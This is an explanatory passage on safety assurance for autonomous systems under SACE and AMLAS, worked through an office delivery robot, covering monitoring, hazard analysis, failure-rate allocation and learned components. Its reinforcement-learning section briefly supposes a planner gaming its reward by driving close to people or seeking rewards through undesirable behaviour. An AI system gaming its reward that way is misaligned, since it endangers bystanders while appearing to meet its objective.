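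The office example illustrates the last cause. A post-room worker who has been told to give way to people will also, without being told, hang back from somebody on crutches and avoid pushing a trolley between two people who are shaking hands. Somebody has to write these requirements down for the robot.

One of the paper's two case studies is AI Clinician, a system that advises on treating sepsis in intensive care. Doctors want it to help cure the patient, but its developers specified a narrower task. The system uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs that it predicts will lead to better-scoring states. It considers only the electronic record of the patient's present condition, so it could work as specified and still recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already had too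 much.

A machine-learned component picks up its behaviour from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because the developer then has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They describe a detector that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. The robot's perception requirement would allow this, because it doesn't require perception to keep reporting the person.

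Developers can narrow a semantic gap by restricting the environment, limiting what the learned components do or leaving the final decision to a person. The first two make the system less useful or more expensive. The third may not work, because busy clinicians can come to accept the system's advice without questioning it. Burton and colleagues found no consensus on how to reduce the gap for automated driving. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps that developers must close before the assurance of AI-based systems matches that of conventional safety-critical ones. A SACE developer should therefore expect some of the gap to remain and record it as an assurance deficit.

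### Robustness

At each tier, the developer must consider whether the design needs robustness, fault tolerance and runtime monitoring to meet its safety requirements.

In SACE, robustness means continuing to deliver the correct service in adverse situations that come from an uncertain environment and that nobody has explicitly defined. For example, two people might carry a large mirror down the corridor. A team that has never thought of mirrors can't write a requirement about them, but it can foresee that the robot might fail to detect something in front of it, and design for that general type of failure.

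Robustness usually comes from redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do a job. The argument has to show that the components are different enough for one to make up for another's limitations. Two identical cameras facing the mirror will both show an empty corridor. An ultrasonic sensor, which measures distance from the echo of a sound pulse, probably won't have the same problem, because the mirror reflects sound back to the robot.

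Software is harder to diversify. Developers can give the work to separate teams or write a separate specification for each version. Using separate teams alone may not be enough, since they could all implement the same mistake from a shared specification. Learned components raise further questions about dependence, such as whether two detectors trained on the same pictures count as different.

### Fault tolerance

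Fault tolerance means still delivering the correct service despite faults in the system itself. The developer has anticipated these faults, so the design can include a way to detect and recover from each one. For example, the robot could compare how far its wheels have turned with how far its lidar shows it has moved. A large difference suggests that the wheels are slipping or a sensor is faulty, and the robot can slow down.

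SACE lists three standard approaches for software:

- **Recovery blocks:** An adjudicator, which is a component that judges the others' output, tests the result. If the result fails the test, the next version of the component takes over.
- **N-version programming:** Several versions with the same function but different designs all produce a result, and the adjudicator compares them to decide which to use.
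- **N-self-checking software:** At least two units each check their own work by one of the methods above, and the system then checks their outputs.

The robot could use a recovery block for planning, with a test that rejects any path passing within 0.5 m of a person. The test checks only distance from people, so it would accept a path down the stairs. Recovery also takes time. If each planner needs 0.08 s, running the backup brings the total to 0.16 s, and the robot stops about 18 cm too close.

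N-version programming does not require defining a test, but the answers have to be comparable. If one planner steers left around a box and another steers right, both are correct, but an adjudicator that averaged their answers would drive the robot into the box.

The argument for fault tolerance has to show that the checks detect the hazardous failures found in Stage 6 and that recovery is fast enough. It can't cover a fault that the analysis missed.

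### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor checks the system's behaviour during operation against defined limits or predictions. It can detect unsafe behaviour without identifying the cause. The robot's monitor might continuously calculate whether the robot can still stop 0.5 m from the nearest person, and apply the brakes if planning hasn't done so in time.

Hawkins and colleagues consider setting the limits one of the biggest challenges and refer developers to the SOC and the hazardous scenarios. If an engineer uses the dry-floor braking figure, the monitor will not intervene until an approaching person is 5.1 m away. On a wet floor, even with the normal 0.4 s response, the robot will still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when they collide. Limits that are too cautious cause unnecessary stops, which the Stage 2 analysis showed can also be dangerous.

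The monitor should be independent of the components it monitors, but SACE allows it to use the same inputs. If it does, it can detect when the planner fails to account for a person, but not when a shared sensor gives the wrong position for that person. Engineers should therefore state in the argument which failures the monitor can detect. An assessor should also check where the monitor runs. Hawkins and colleagues warn that engineers often introduce errors when they turn a logical design into a physical one. For example, the planner and the monitor could be separate in the logical design but run on the same computer, where one crash would stop both.

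Monitors can also watch for gradual deterioration. If the average distance at which the robot detects people falls from 9 m to 8 m over a month, the robot still meets its requirement, but its lens probably needs cleaning.

### How the design could fail

A design can satisfy every safety requirement and still do something dangerous. In Stage 6, the developer looks for these hazardous failures by considering how each part could deviate from its intended behaviour, taking into account the known limits of the chosen components. These failures can happen without a component breaking. In one of the guidance's examples, the cameras on a passenger shuttle work poorly when strong sunlight arrives at an acute angle to the road, so the shuttle could drive too close to the footpath.

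While the design is still abstract, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a guide-word study (HAZOP). Once the team has chosen actual components, it can use failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with the ways a component can fail and works forward to the consequences. Fault tree analysis can then help trace the causes of a hazard.

The guide-words need careful interpretation, because errors in perception can be subtle. The middle column gives SACE's readings, and the last applies them to the office robot:

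| Guide-word | Meaning for perception | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More | Detects more than one object when only one is present | A person and their reflection look like two people, and the robot stops suddenly in front of a trolley |
| Less | Detects fewer objects than are present | Two people close together look like one, and the robot steers around one into the other |
| As well as | Classifies an extra area as navigable | The robot treats the floor behind a glass wall as free space |
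| Part of | Detects only part of an object | The robot detects a trolley but not the pole sticking out of it |
| Other than | Classifies an object as something else | The robot takes a resting guide dog for a bag and doesn't expect it to move |
| Intermittent | Detects or classifies an object only some of the time | A person disappears for three pictures, and planning cancels the stop |
| Erroneous but credible | Produces wrong but believable information | The robot places a person at 9 m who is actually at 7.3 m |

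For autonomous systems, SACE suggests adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second deserves attention because simple checks won't catch it. Software can reject a report of a person 900 m away in an office corridor, but a report of 9 m is plausible. If perception places an approaching person 1.7 m too far away, the robot doesn't react until they are 5.6 m away, and on a wet floor it hits them at about 0.4 m/s. A monitor that uses the same data won't detect the error.

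SACE's examples don't include "late", although perception has a time limit. A team should add it.

### Following one failure round the loop

In one of the guidance's invented examples, an office robot's object detector may miss translucent walls, and the proposed mitigation is to add a different type of sensor. After any design change made as a mitigation, the developer must repeat the failure analysis in case the change has introduced new hazardous failures. The guidance doesn't show this repeat analysis for the robot.

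Suppose the robot relies on a lidar, whose beam passes through the glass and measures the distance to whatever is behind it. The team adds an ultrasonic sensor with a range of 3.0 m. At top speed on a wet floor, the robot needs about 2.5 m to stop, so the new sensor gives it just enough room to stop 0.5 m from the wall. The team then repeats the HAZOP:

| Guide-word | New failure | Possible response |
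|---|---|---|
| Less | The robot approaches the glass at a shallow angle, and the echo bounces away from it | Mark the glass on the robot's map and slow down near it |
| Less | A thick coat absorbs the sound, and the software ignores a person because only the lidar detected them | Report an object if either sensor detects it |
| More | The sensor picks up another robot's pulses, and the robot stops for nothing | Give each robot a distinctive pulse |
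| Late | Combining the two sensors' data takes perception 0.05 s longer, and the robot stops 15 cm closer to people | Speed up the software or divide the 0.4 s differently |

The thick coat is the most serious finding. If the software requires both sensors to agree, the robot still can't detect the glass, because the lidar will never confirm it, and the robot becomes worse at detecting people in thick coats. Accepting a report from either sensor solves both problems but also accepts false detections from both, so the team has to analyse unnecessary stops again. The team also has to return to Stage 4 to revise the timing requirements because of the extra 0.05 s. Marking the glass on the map creates a new dependency, since somebody has to update the map when the office installs another partition.

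SACE has no rule for when to stop. The developer has to argue that the mitigations for each identified failure are sufficient, and that depends on what counts as "sufficiently safe".

The text explicitly requires the developer to repeat the analysis only after a design change, but the developer may also mitigate a failure by adding safety requirements or limiting where and how the system operates. These mitigations could also cause problems. For example, if the developer left the sensors unchanged and limited the robot to 0.5 m/s beside glass walls, the slower robot might delay people during an evacuation. The developer should therefore repeat the analysis after any mitigation.

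Keeping the safety case up to date with all these changes is also a practical problem. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found practitioners worked out the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes without any traceability information. Wei and colleagues present software that links a safety case to the documents it relies on and automatically identifies the claims affected by a change, and they demonstrate it on an underwater vehicle.

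### The three arguments

The developer fills in the argument patterns of all three stages at every tier. These are the claims that do most of the work:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.3 | This tier's requirements adequately capture a given requirement from the tier above | Requirements justification report |
| G5.2 | The design decisions are appropriate to ensure that the system can meet the requirements | Design justification |
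| G5.3 | The design process is sufficient to keep hazardous errors out | Review of the design process |
| G5.4 | The design is sufficiently free from errors that could contribute to hazards | Design review report |
| G6.1 | The team has correctly identified the potential hazardous failures | Safety analysis report |
| G6.4 | Mitigations are in place for a given failure | New requirements, design justification or SOC |
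| G6.5 | Those mitigations are sufficient | Safety analysis report |

(Two other claims in the Stage 6 diagram share the number G6.7, so a developer should renumber one of them.)

The Stage 5 claims concern whether the design makes it possible to meet the requirements. Verification in Stage 8 covers whether the finished robot meets them. The design's reviewer must be independent of the people who created it and, for a high-risk system, may need to come from another organisation.

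The optional claims about robustness, fault tolerance and monitoring are weak because their wording is only that a measure "helps ensure" that the requirements are met, and almost any extra sensor helps a little. To make these claims useful, a team would need to specify which failures each measure deals with and the conditions in which it works. A team that leaves one of the claims out should record why, since it still had to consider the measure.

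G6.5 depends on an up-to-date safety analysis report. If the latest version predates the ultrasonic sensor, it may identify glass walls as a problem, but it can't show that the sensor solves it.

There is limited evidence that patterns like these make systems safer. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried the software patterns behind SACE's tier structure in two real-world case studies and reported favourable results, but the patterns had been developed at their own university. *Assurance of System Safety*, a literature survey by Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), found a lack of research on how patterns improve safety claims and on breaking system safety down into separate local concerns, which the developer does at every tier.

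### Signs of weak work

Requirements copied from the tier above are easy to spot. For example, "Perception shall ensure that the robot stops at least 0.5 m from people" shows that nobody has worked out what perception has to do. The number of requirements should grow as the design becomes more detailed, so a tier with the same number as the one above is worth checking. Where the team has divided up a time or distance, an assessor can add up the parts and check whether anything is missing.

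Hawkins and Kelly allow a subtler shortcut in their software patterns. A developer can state as an assumption, rather than argue, that a tier's requirements capture those of the tier above. Hawkins and Kelly warn that this significantly reduces the assurance achieved. An assessor who finds such an assumption in a SACE safety case should ask for the missing argument.

The document history shows whether the team analysed the design again after changing it. A failure analysis that has only one version, dated after the design was finished, probably had no effect on the design. The assessor can choose one mitigation, such as the ultrasonic sensor, and look for the second analysis, the failures it found and the requirements that changed as a result. If the second analysis found nothing new, the assessor should ask whether the sensor detects somebody in a thick coat walking towards the robot.

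## Joining the system argument to arguments for learned perception and control

As the developer breaks requirements down tier by tier, some are assigned to a component that uses machine learning, such as the office robot's camera software for detecting people. York's AMLAS guidance covers the safety argument for one such component, and Lloyd's Register Foundation describes SACE as guidance that "sits above" AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues refer to AMLAS in SACE 1.1's scope overview and in notes on requirements and verification, but they provide no argument pattern for joining the two.

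The team therefore has to design the join between the two arguments. If it does this badly, both arguments can look sound while the robot is unsafe. For example, the machine learning developers might show that the detector works in corridors with plaster walls, while the system engineers rely on it beside glass.

### What AMLAS needs and what it claims

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published AMLAS safety case for part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. The join depends mainly on the scoping stage, which has four inputs:

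- the system's safety requirements
- a description of the operating environment
- a description of the system and its architecture
- a description of the machine learning component, including its role and interfaces

The team uses these to work out which safety requirements apply to the component. The top claim of the AMLAS argument is that the component satisfies those requirements in the defined environment. "Component" means the trained model together with the hardware and software that run it, so a detector that is accurate in the laboratory but too slow on the robot's computer would not meet the requirements.

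The claim depends on an explicit assumption that the component's requirements are right. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues leave the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its diagram only that the system safety process "has identified" the requirements, but the accompanying text adds "correctly". A developer should include "correctly", because a team can identify a requirement and still get it wrong.

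AMLAS mainly concerns off-line supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before deployment. A people detector trained on labelled pictures of corridors fits this well. Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional models, such as image classifiers, rather than generative ones, such as large language models.

Version 1 of the guidance, from February 2021, and the 2025 article have the same inputs and top claim. But the *AMLAS Tool User Guide* (2022), from AAIP, the York programme that developed AMLAS, follows version 1.1, so a safety case should state which version the team used.

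### Which SACE documents supply the inputs

SACE has no table matching its documents to these inputs, but the descriptions in the two texts are similar enough to build one from. The letters are the labels used in each text.

| AMLAS document | SACE documents that supply it | For the robot's detector |
|---|---|---|
| A: System safety requirements | Definition of "sufficiently safe" (K), SOC (L), tier requirements (Q), safety analysis report (BB) | The robot must stop at least 0.5 m from people, and an unreported person is a hazardous failure |
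| B: Operating environment | ODM (B), operating scenarios (E) | Glass and plaster walls, light of at least 100 lux, people coming round blind corners |
| C: System description | Autonomous capabilities (D), tier design (W) | Camera, lidar, planner and brakes, with nobody supervising |
| D: Component description | The part of the tier design (W) that covers the component | Receives ten pictures a second and outputs people's positions |
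| E: Requirements allocated to the component | The component's requirements (Q) and their justification report (R) | Report a person in the path who comes within 7.3 m |

The first four rows are inputs to AMLAS's scoping stage, and the last is its output. The letters are easy to confuse, because E means operating scenarios in SACE but the component's requirements in AMLAS. A team that uses both can avoid confusion by adding a prefix to each label.

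The SACE documents may also need more detail before they can be used in AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues want the system's safety requirements to state how much risk is acceptable, and they want the safety process to identify the specific failures through which the component could contribute to a hazard. If "sufficiently safe" is defined without numbers, no one can work out from it how often the detector may miss a person.

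A learned component can also be sensitive to details that don't matter to the rest of the system. In one of AMLAS's examples, models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. In the office, carpet colour might be such a detail. The team had no reason in Stage 1 to distinguish blue carpet from green, but a detector trained only on pictures of blue carpet might miss somebody in green trousers on a green one. The team would then have to split that element of the ODM by colour.

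The test conditions also have to match the ODM. For a road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list the conditions to vary, including rain, fog, glare, ambient light and how much of the sign is hidden, up to 50%. If the robot's developers used the same limit for people, their argument wouldn't cover somebody who is 70% hidden behind a trolley, even though the ODM includes trolleys and people.

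### Where the two arguments meet

SACE's tier pattern can support a safety requirement with evidence gathered at the same tier (claim G8) or with the design one tier down (claim G9). The AMLAS argument could go under either claim.

Putting an AMLAS safety case under G8 could easily reduce its argument to a set of test results. G8 seems the natural place because the safety case contains a great deal of evidence about the component, but SACE's pattern for G8 has only two branches, testing and formal verification. An AMLAS argument also covers whether the training data suit the environment and whether the component still works once engineers have installed it.

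G9 fits better. At the perception tier, the requirement to report people passes down to the detector, and AMLAS's top claim replaces another round of SACE's claims about requirements. The team can then use G8 for tests of the camera, detector and lidar working together.

The AMLAS claim doesn't replace G6, the claim that the developer has acceptably managed the hazardous failures at each tier. A detector could report every real person and also mistake a life-sized cardboard cutout in reception for a person, so the system team still has to analyse what the robot would do in that case.

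For the join to hold, an assessor should be able to confirm that:

- both arguments use the same version of the component's requirements
- the environment in the AMLAS argument covers the whole ODM, or the system keeps the robot within the part that it does cover
- the system description matches the current design
- the system argument shows that the component's requirements are right

### Who writes the component's requirement

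SACE is inconsistent about whether it covers requirements for individual components. Its scope overview excludes them, but the explanation of the tier pattern and the car example in Stage 4 both include them. AMLAS is also ambiguous, since its first activity produces the component's requirements but its argument assumes that they are right. A team could conclude from each document that the other covers the justification for these requirements, and so never provide it.

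AMLAS assumes that the system's safety case will show that the requirement is right, so the system team has to own the requirement. Only that team knows how quickly the robot brakes, what other sensors it has and how many collisions are acceptable. The machine learning developers should still take part, because they know what a detector can achieve. Paterson and colleagues also want system safety engineers and machine learning developers to agree on the context, to avoid assumptions that would invalidate the safety case.

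The machine learning developers then write a second, more technical set of requirements for the model:

| Requirement | Example | Who writes it | Claim that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The robot shall stop at least 0.5 m from a person in its path | System team | SACE G3.3 |
| Component | The detector shall report people in the path within 7.3 m, in all but a stated share of encounters | System team, with the machine learning developers | SACE G4.3 |
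| Model | Maximum miss rate per picture and maximum position error, in every condition in the ODM | Machine learning developers, with the system team checking | AMLAS G2.3 |

Part of a component's safety requirement can be lost when it is translated into a requirement for the model. In one of AMLAS's examples, a detector has to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the model, this becomes a requirement that every box it draws round a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. That requirement is not enough on its own, because a model that drew no boxes would meet it.

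Paterson and colleagues give a fuller example, a detector for stop signs. They start with the number of signs a car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs it passes, how many video frames show each one and how far away the car has to start braking. They arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It detects a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
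- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

For the model, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted box fits the sign. A good result on one can offset a poor result on another, so the score alone doesn't show that the detector finds 95% of signs. They do require the developer to show that the chosen score satisfies all three requirements, but keeping three separate limits would make this easier to check.

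Error limits set per frame can also mislead. At ten frames a second, if the robot's detector reported a non-existent person in 1% of frames, it would do so 360 times an hour.

### Dividing up an acceptable failure rate

Suppose the building's owner accepts one contact between the robot and a person or object per 10,000 hours of operation, and the robot meets something in its path 20 times an hour. These figures, like the others for the robot, are illustrative. The robot then has 200,000 encounters in 10,000 hours and can fail in at most one of them, or 5 in a million. The 99.99% success rate considered in Stage 3 would allow 20 times as many failures.

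If the learned detector were the robot's only way of noticing obstacles, it would have to achieve this by itself. But Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues allow a team to ask less of a learned component if other, conventional components provide redundancy. Suppose the robot also has a lidar, with conventional software that stops the robot for anything in its path, and that this second channel misses one object in 1,000. The robot now hits something only if both channels miss it. If their misses are independent, the detector's miss rate *p* has to satisfy

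*p* × 1/1,000 ≤ 5/1,000,000

The detector may therefore miss 5 objects in 1,000. The second channel has made its requirement 1,000 times easier.

This calculation gives the whole allowance to detection failures. Planning mistakes and brake failures also cause contacts, and if the team reserved half of the allowance for those, the detector could miss only 2.5 in 1,000. The team shouldn't count on people stepping out of the way of a robot that hasn't detected them. Some will, but somebody on crutches may not be able to, so the robot would be least safe for the people it could injure most seriously.

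The machine learning developers also have to convert a miss rate per encounter into one per picture. In the worst case from Stage 4, each missed picture uses up 0.3 m of the 0.5 m gap. The robot can therefore safely miss the first picture of the person within 7.3 m, but not the first two. If misses in successive pictures were independent, a miss rate of 7% per picture would be good enough, since 0.07 × 0.07 is about 5 in 1,000.

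Successive pictures show the same person in the same coat under the same light, so misses may not be independent. If a detector that misses the person in the first picture always misses them in the second, it must miss no more than 0.5% of pictures. A requirement to detect people in 95% of pictures, like the one for stop signs, would be strict enough if misses were independent, but ten times too lax if they always occurred together. The developers need to measure how often misses occur in a row.

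### When both channels miss the same thing

The calculation is valid only if the lidar detects the objects the camera misses as reliably as it detects everything else. A black coat in a dim corridor is hard for the camera to pick out, and it also reflects little of the lidar's light. If the lidar misses one in ten of the objects the camera misses, the robot fails in 500 of every million encounters, or once every 100 hours.

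A glass wall is worse because it is transparent to both the camera and the lidar. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a glass wall across the robot's path, and both channels always miss it. These encounters alone would cause 100 failures per million encounters, which is 20 times the allowance. The robot would hit a glass wall every 500 hours on average, however well it detected people.

| Situation | Misses the detector is allowed |
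|---|---|
| No second channel | 5 in a million |
| Lidar misses one object in 1,000, independently of the detector | 5 in 1,000 |
| Lidar misses one in ten of the objects that the detector misses | 5 in 100,000 |
| One encounter in 10,000 is with glass that both channels miss | None, because the glass alone exceeds the allowance |
| The same, with an ultrasonic sensor that misses one glass wall in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |

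In the last row, the ultrasonic sensor reduces the failures caused by glass to 1 in a million encounters. This leaves 4 in a million for everything else, so the detector may miss only 4 objects in 1,000 instead of 5. The remaining glass failures make the detector's requirement stricter, even though it isn't expected to detect the glass wall.

An assessor should therefore ask how often the lidar misses the objects that the detector misses, since this rate may differ from the lidar's overall miss rate. Measuring it takes a lot of testing, because the team first has to collect enough objects that the detector missed (Stage 8 covers the number of tests).

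### Recording the join as a contract

An assume-guarantee contract lists the conditions that a component depends on and what the component will do if they hold. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, mention an early use of contracts for this purpose, a 2017 framework by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann for learned components in automated driving. A contract for the robot's detector might look like this:

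| Part | Condition | Who has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The corridor has at least 100 lux of light | System team |
| Assumption | The camera is at its approved height and delivers ten pictures a second | System team |
| Assumption | People approach at no more than 1.5 m/s | System team |
| Assumption | Another sensor detects glass walls | System team |
| Guarantee | The detector reports a person's position within 0.1 s of receiving the picture | Machine learning developers |
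| Guarantee | It misses no more than 4 in 1,000 people and objects other than glass walls | Machine learning developers |

The machine learning developers have to show that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. The system team has to show that the assumptions hold throughout the ODM, or that the robot can detect when one fails and respond safely. For example, if the corridor lights go out, the guarantees no longer apply, even though nothing is wrong with the detector.

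The third assumption is the weakest, for the reasons given in Stage 1. The contract makes this weakness harder to overlook because someone on the system team has to sign it.

GSN also has an extension for arguments divided into modules. The system argument can include an "away goal", which is a claim supported in another module. Here it would be AMLAS's top claim. A contract module can record how a claim in one module supports the argument in another. This makes the join visible and lets the machine learning developers revise their argument without redrawing everything else. But an away goal can point to a claim about a different environment from the one in the system argument, and the notation won't reveal the mismatch.

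A small team could use both, with a one-page contract cited as context in the two arguments. But the contract would include only the assumptions that somebody thought of. For example, if the detector works only because the office has matt floors and nobody has noticed, that assumption will be missing from the contract.

### What has to go back up

SACE and AMLAS each have a feedback thread that links their own stages, but the team has to link the two documents itself. This is necessary because the machine learning developers will discover things that change the system argument.

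One of these is the detector's measured performance. Suppose it misses 6 objects in 1,000 instead of the permitted 4. The robot would then fail in 7 of every million encounters, including the one caused by glass, and have a contact about every 7,100 hours. The system team could look for a lidar that misses only one object in 1,500, restrict the robot to hours with no more than 14 encounters, or ask the owner to accept the higher rate. The machine learning developers shouldn't make this choice alone by relaxing the detector's requirement, since they don't decide how much risk is acceptable.

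The developers also have to report the conditions they couldn't test. If they have no pictures of guide dogs, the system team can arrange to collect some, rely on the lidar to detect dogs, or remove dogs from the ODM. The last option is realistic only if somebody can keep dogs away from the robot.

Changes on the system side can invalidate the detector's argument too. For example, the designers might lower the camera by 20 cm to make room for larger packages. The detector's software hasn't changed, but its training pictures now show people from the wrong height. After retraining, the detector might miss fewer objects overall but more of the ones that the lidar also misses, so the team has to measure the overlap again.

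AMLAS's deployment stage produces a log of the component's erroneous outputs. This log should go to the people who analyse hazardous failures in SACE's Stage 6, because it contains real examples of errors they would otherwise have to imagine.

### When the learned component controls the robot

So far, the learned component has only reported what it detects, and conventional software has decided what to do. A learned planner makes those decisions itself. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results.

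AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, though its developers expected parts of it to help with other kinds of machine learning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club has since adapted its own objectives, including one that implied supervised learning by referring to "training, test and verification data". That objective now refers to inputs that are inconsistent with those in training.

Imrie and colleagues, who also work at York, have gone further and adapted AMLAS itself. In their version, AMLAS-RL, the scoping stage stays the same, but several later parts change:

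- **Requirements:** Safe control depends on a whole sequence of actions, so the component's requirements overlap with those of the system. The more of the system it controls, the greater the overlap.
- **Data:** Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace fixed datasets. The simulator has to reproduce the real environment accurately and cover enough of it.
- **Training:** The developers record the reward function, because the software may find a way to earn rewards through undesirable behaviour.
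- **Deployment:** The log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of events and not just single outputs.

Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. After the developers tested the trained vehicle, a separate verification team ran its own tests, including some that started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The verification team also built a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from another 5,000 trials and used it to check the requirements.

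| Measure | Required | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starting near the obstacle (250 trials) | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

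The vehicle passed every test except those near the obstacle, where it missed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the plans for training and testing. The random trials did not reveal the problem, which is a good reason to have a separate team choose difficult starting positions.

Even the passing results don't firmly show that the requirements are met. With 1,000 trials, an observed success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones is that the vehicle never spends more than 20 steps in them, but the table gives averages. With an average of about 16, many missions could exceed 20.

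The printed formulas contain two errors. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for collisions, and the formal versions of the goal and collision requirements have their labels swapped. The results suggest that these are misprints and the software was correct. But a reviewer of a real safety case would have to find such errors, because a mathematical proof of the wrong property does not show that the system is safe.

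In this example, the learned controller had complete control of the vehicle, so Imrie and colleagues used the system's requirements as the component's requirements without translating them. The AMLAS-RL argument then joins the SACE argument at the top level of the design. If the office robot had a controller like this, "stop at least 0.5 m from a person" would be both a requirement in the SOC and a requirement on the component. AMLAS-RL's top claim would have to cover almost everything that SACE normally divides among perception, planning and actuation.

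A learned planner also makes the failure-rate calculation less reliable, because it affects how many encounters the robot has. If the planner learns that the quickest route goes through the canteen at lunchtime, the robot might have 40 encounters an hour instead of 20. The rate of contacts would double even if the failure rate per encounter stayed the same. A planner rewarded for fast deliveries might also learn to drive close to people because they tend to step aside.

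One remedy is a shield, a conventional component that replaces a dangerous command with one known to be safe. Imrie and colleagues suggest this for their vehicle. They also describe SARL, a 2025 framework for driverless cars that combines reinforcement learning with a layer of formal safety rules. Those rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model that also supplies the car-following rule in Stage 3.

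### Driving models trained end to end

An end-to-end driving model uses one learned network to turn camera images into steering and speed commands. Engineers can train it with imitation of human drivers, reinforcement learning, or both. Imitating recorded driving is a form of off-line supervised learning, so a model trained this way could fall within AMLAS's main focus. But the AMLAS examples are mostly detectors and classifiers, and SACE 1.1 has no guidance for end-to-end models.

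These models make it harder to separate understanding from deciding the way SACE does. If a car drives into a roundabout in front of a cyclist, its developer may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist and went anyway. Training the network to also output the objects it detects would help the developer find faults, but it wouldn't prove that those detections determined the steering.

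There is still a good case for using SACE on such a car. The ODM and the operating scenarios don't depend on how the car works inside. A hazardous scenario doesn't specify the system's internal estimate of its surroundings, so "the car enters the roundabout with a cyclist to its right" is just as useful for an end-to-end model. The SOC covers only externally visible behaviour. SACE also lets a developer support a requirement with evidence at a single tier, so the tier pattern doesn't strictly need a separate detector. AMLAS-RL shows that a team can at least organise an argument around a component that turns sensor data directly into commands for the wheels.

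The case against applying SACE to a single network is strongest in the middle of the process, where SACE relies on engineers allocating requirements to separate components. With one network, they can't give perception 0.2 s and planning 0.1 s, or apply HAZOP guide-words to a list of detected people. Imrie and colleagues point out that specific decisions by learned controllers of this type are difficult to understand or justify, which undermines the Stage 5 design review. Nearly all the support for the safety case then has to come from testing the whole car, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test a complex environment exhaustively.

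The sensible approach is to use SACE to define the operating context, the hazardous scenarios and the SOC, but not to rely on the end-to-end model alone to satisfy the SOC. A developer could add a conventional emergency braking system with its own sensors, and break its requirements down in the usual way. With the office robot's figures, if that system missed one dangerous command in 1,000, the learned model could give such a command in 5 encounters in 1,000, instead of 5 in a million, and still meet the target. But if the braking system used the same camera as the model, low sun could blind both at once, and the developer would lose most of that benefit.

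## Keeping the system safe outside its defined context

Stages 2 to 6 deal mainly with a system that stays within its operating context. In Stage 7, the developer considers what happens when the system leaves the ODM while it is still acting on its own. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways this can happen, shown here for the office robot:

| How the system ends up outside | Office robot |
|---|---|
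| Conditions change suddenly | Every light in the corridor goes out at once |
| The system fails to recognise the boundary | The robot rolls through an open fire door and treats the loading ramp as more corridor |
| The boundary is vague or has moved | The ODM includes wet floors but doesn't specify when a wet floor becomes a flooded one |
| The system recognises the boundary too late | The light fades, and the robot reacts several seconds after the camera has started missing people |
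| The system recognises the boundary but can't hand over | The robot calls a technician and nobody answers |
| The system leaves autonomous mode too slowly | A technician takes the controls, but the robot keeps steering for another three seconds |

In the fifth case, carrying on autonomously may be the safest option left. In one of the guidance's examples of a vague boundary, a farm robot can work in rain but not snow, and the rain gradually turns to sleet and then snow. (The list refers readers to examples 28 and 29, but the matching ones are 27 and 28.)

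### The three claims

The developer has to show that the system recognises when it is leaving the ODM, stays safe outside it, and stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. The argument pattern develops these claims as follows:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G7.1 | The system is aware when it is leaving the ODM | G7.4 and G7.5 |
| G7.4 | The system's working interpretation of the boundary is appropriate | Interpretation of the ODM boundary |
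| G7.5 | Hazardous recognition failures are sufficiently mitigated | ODM boundary assessment report |
| G7.2 | The system follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODM | G7.8, G7.9 and G7.10 |
| G7.8 | The team has identified the hazardous scenarios outside the ODM | Out of context analysis report |
| G7.9 | The strategy minimises the risk of those scenarios | Strategy justification report |
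| G7.10 | The system implements the strategy | Outside ODM verification report |
| G7.3 | The system remains safe during all transitions across the boundary | G7.11 and G7.12 |
| G7.11 | The team has sufficiently identified the unsafe transitions | Transition assessment report |
| G7.12 | The risk of those transitions is minimised | Transition assessment report |

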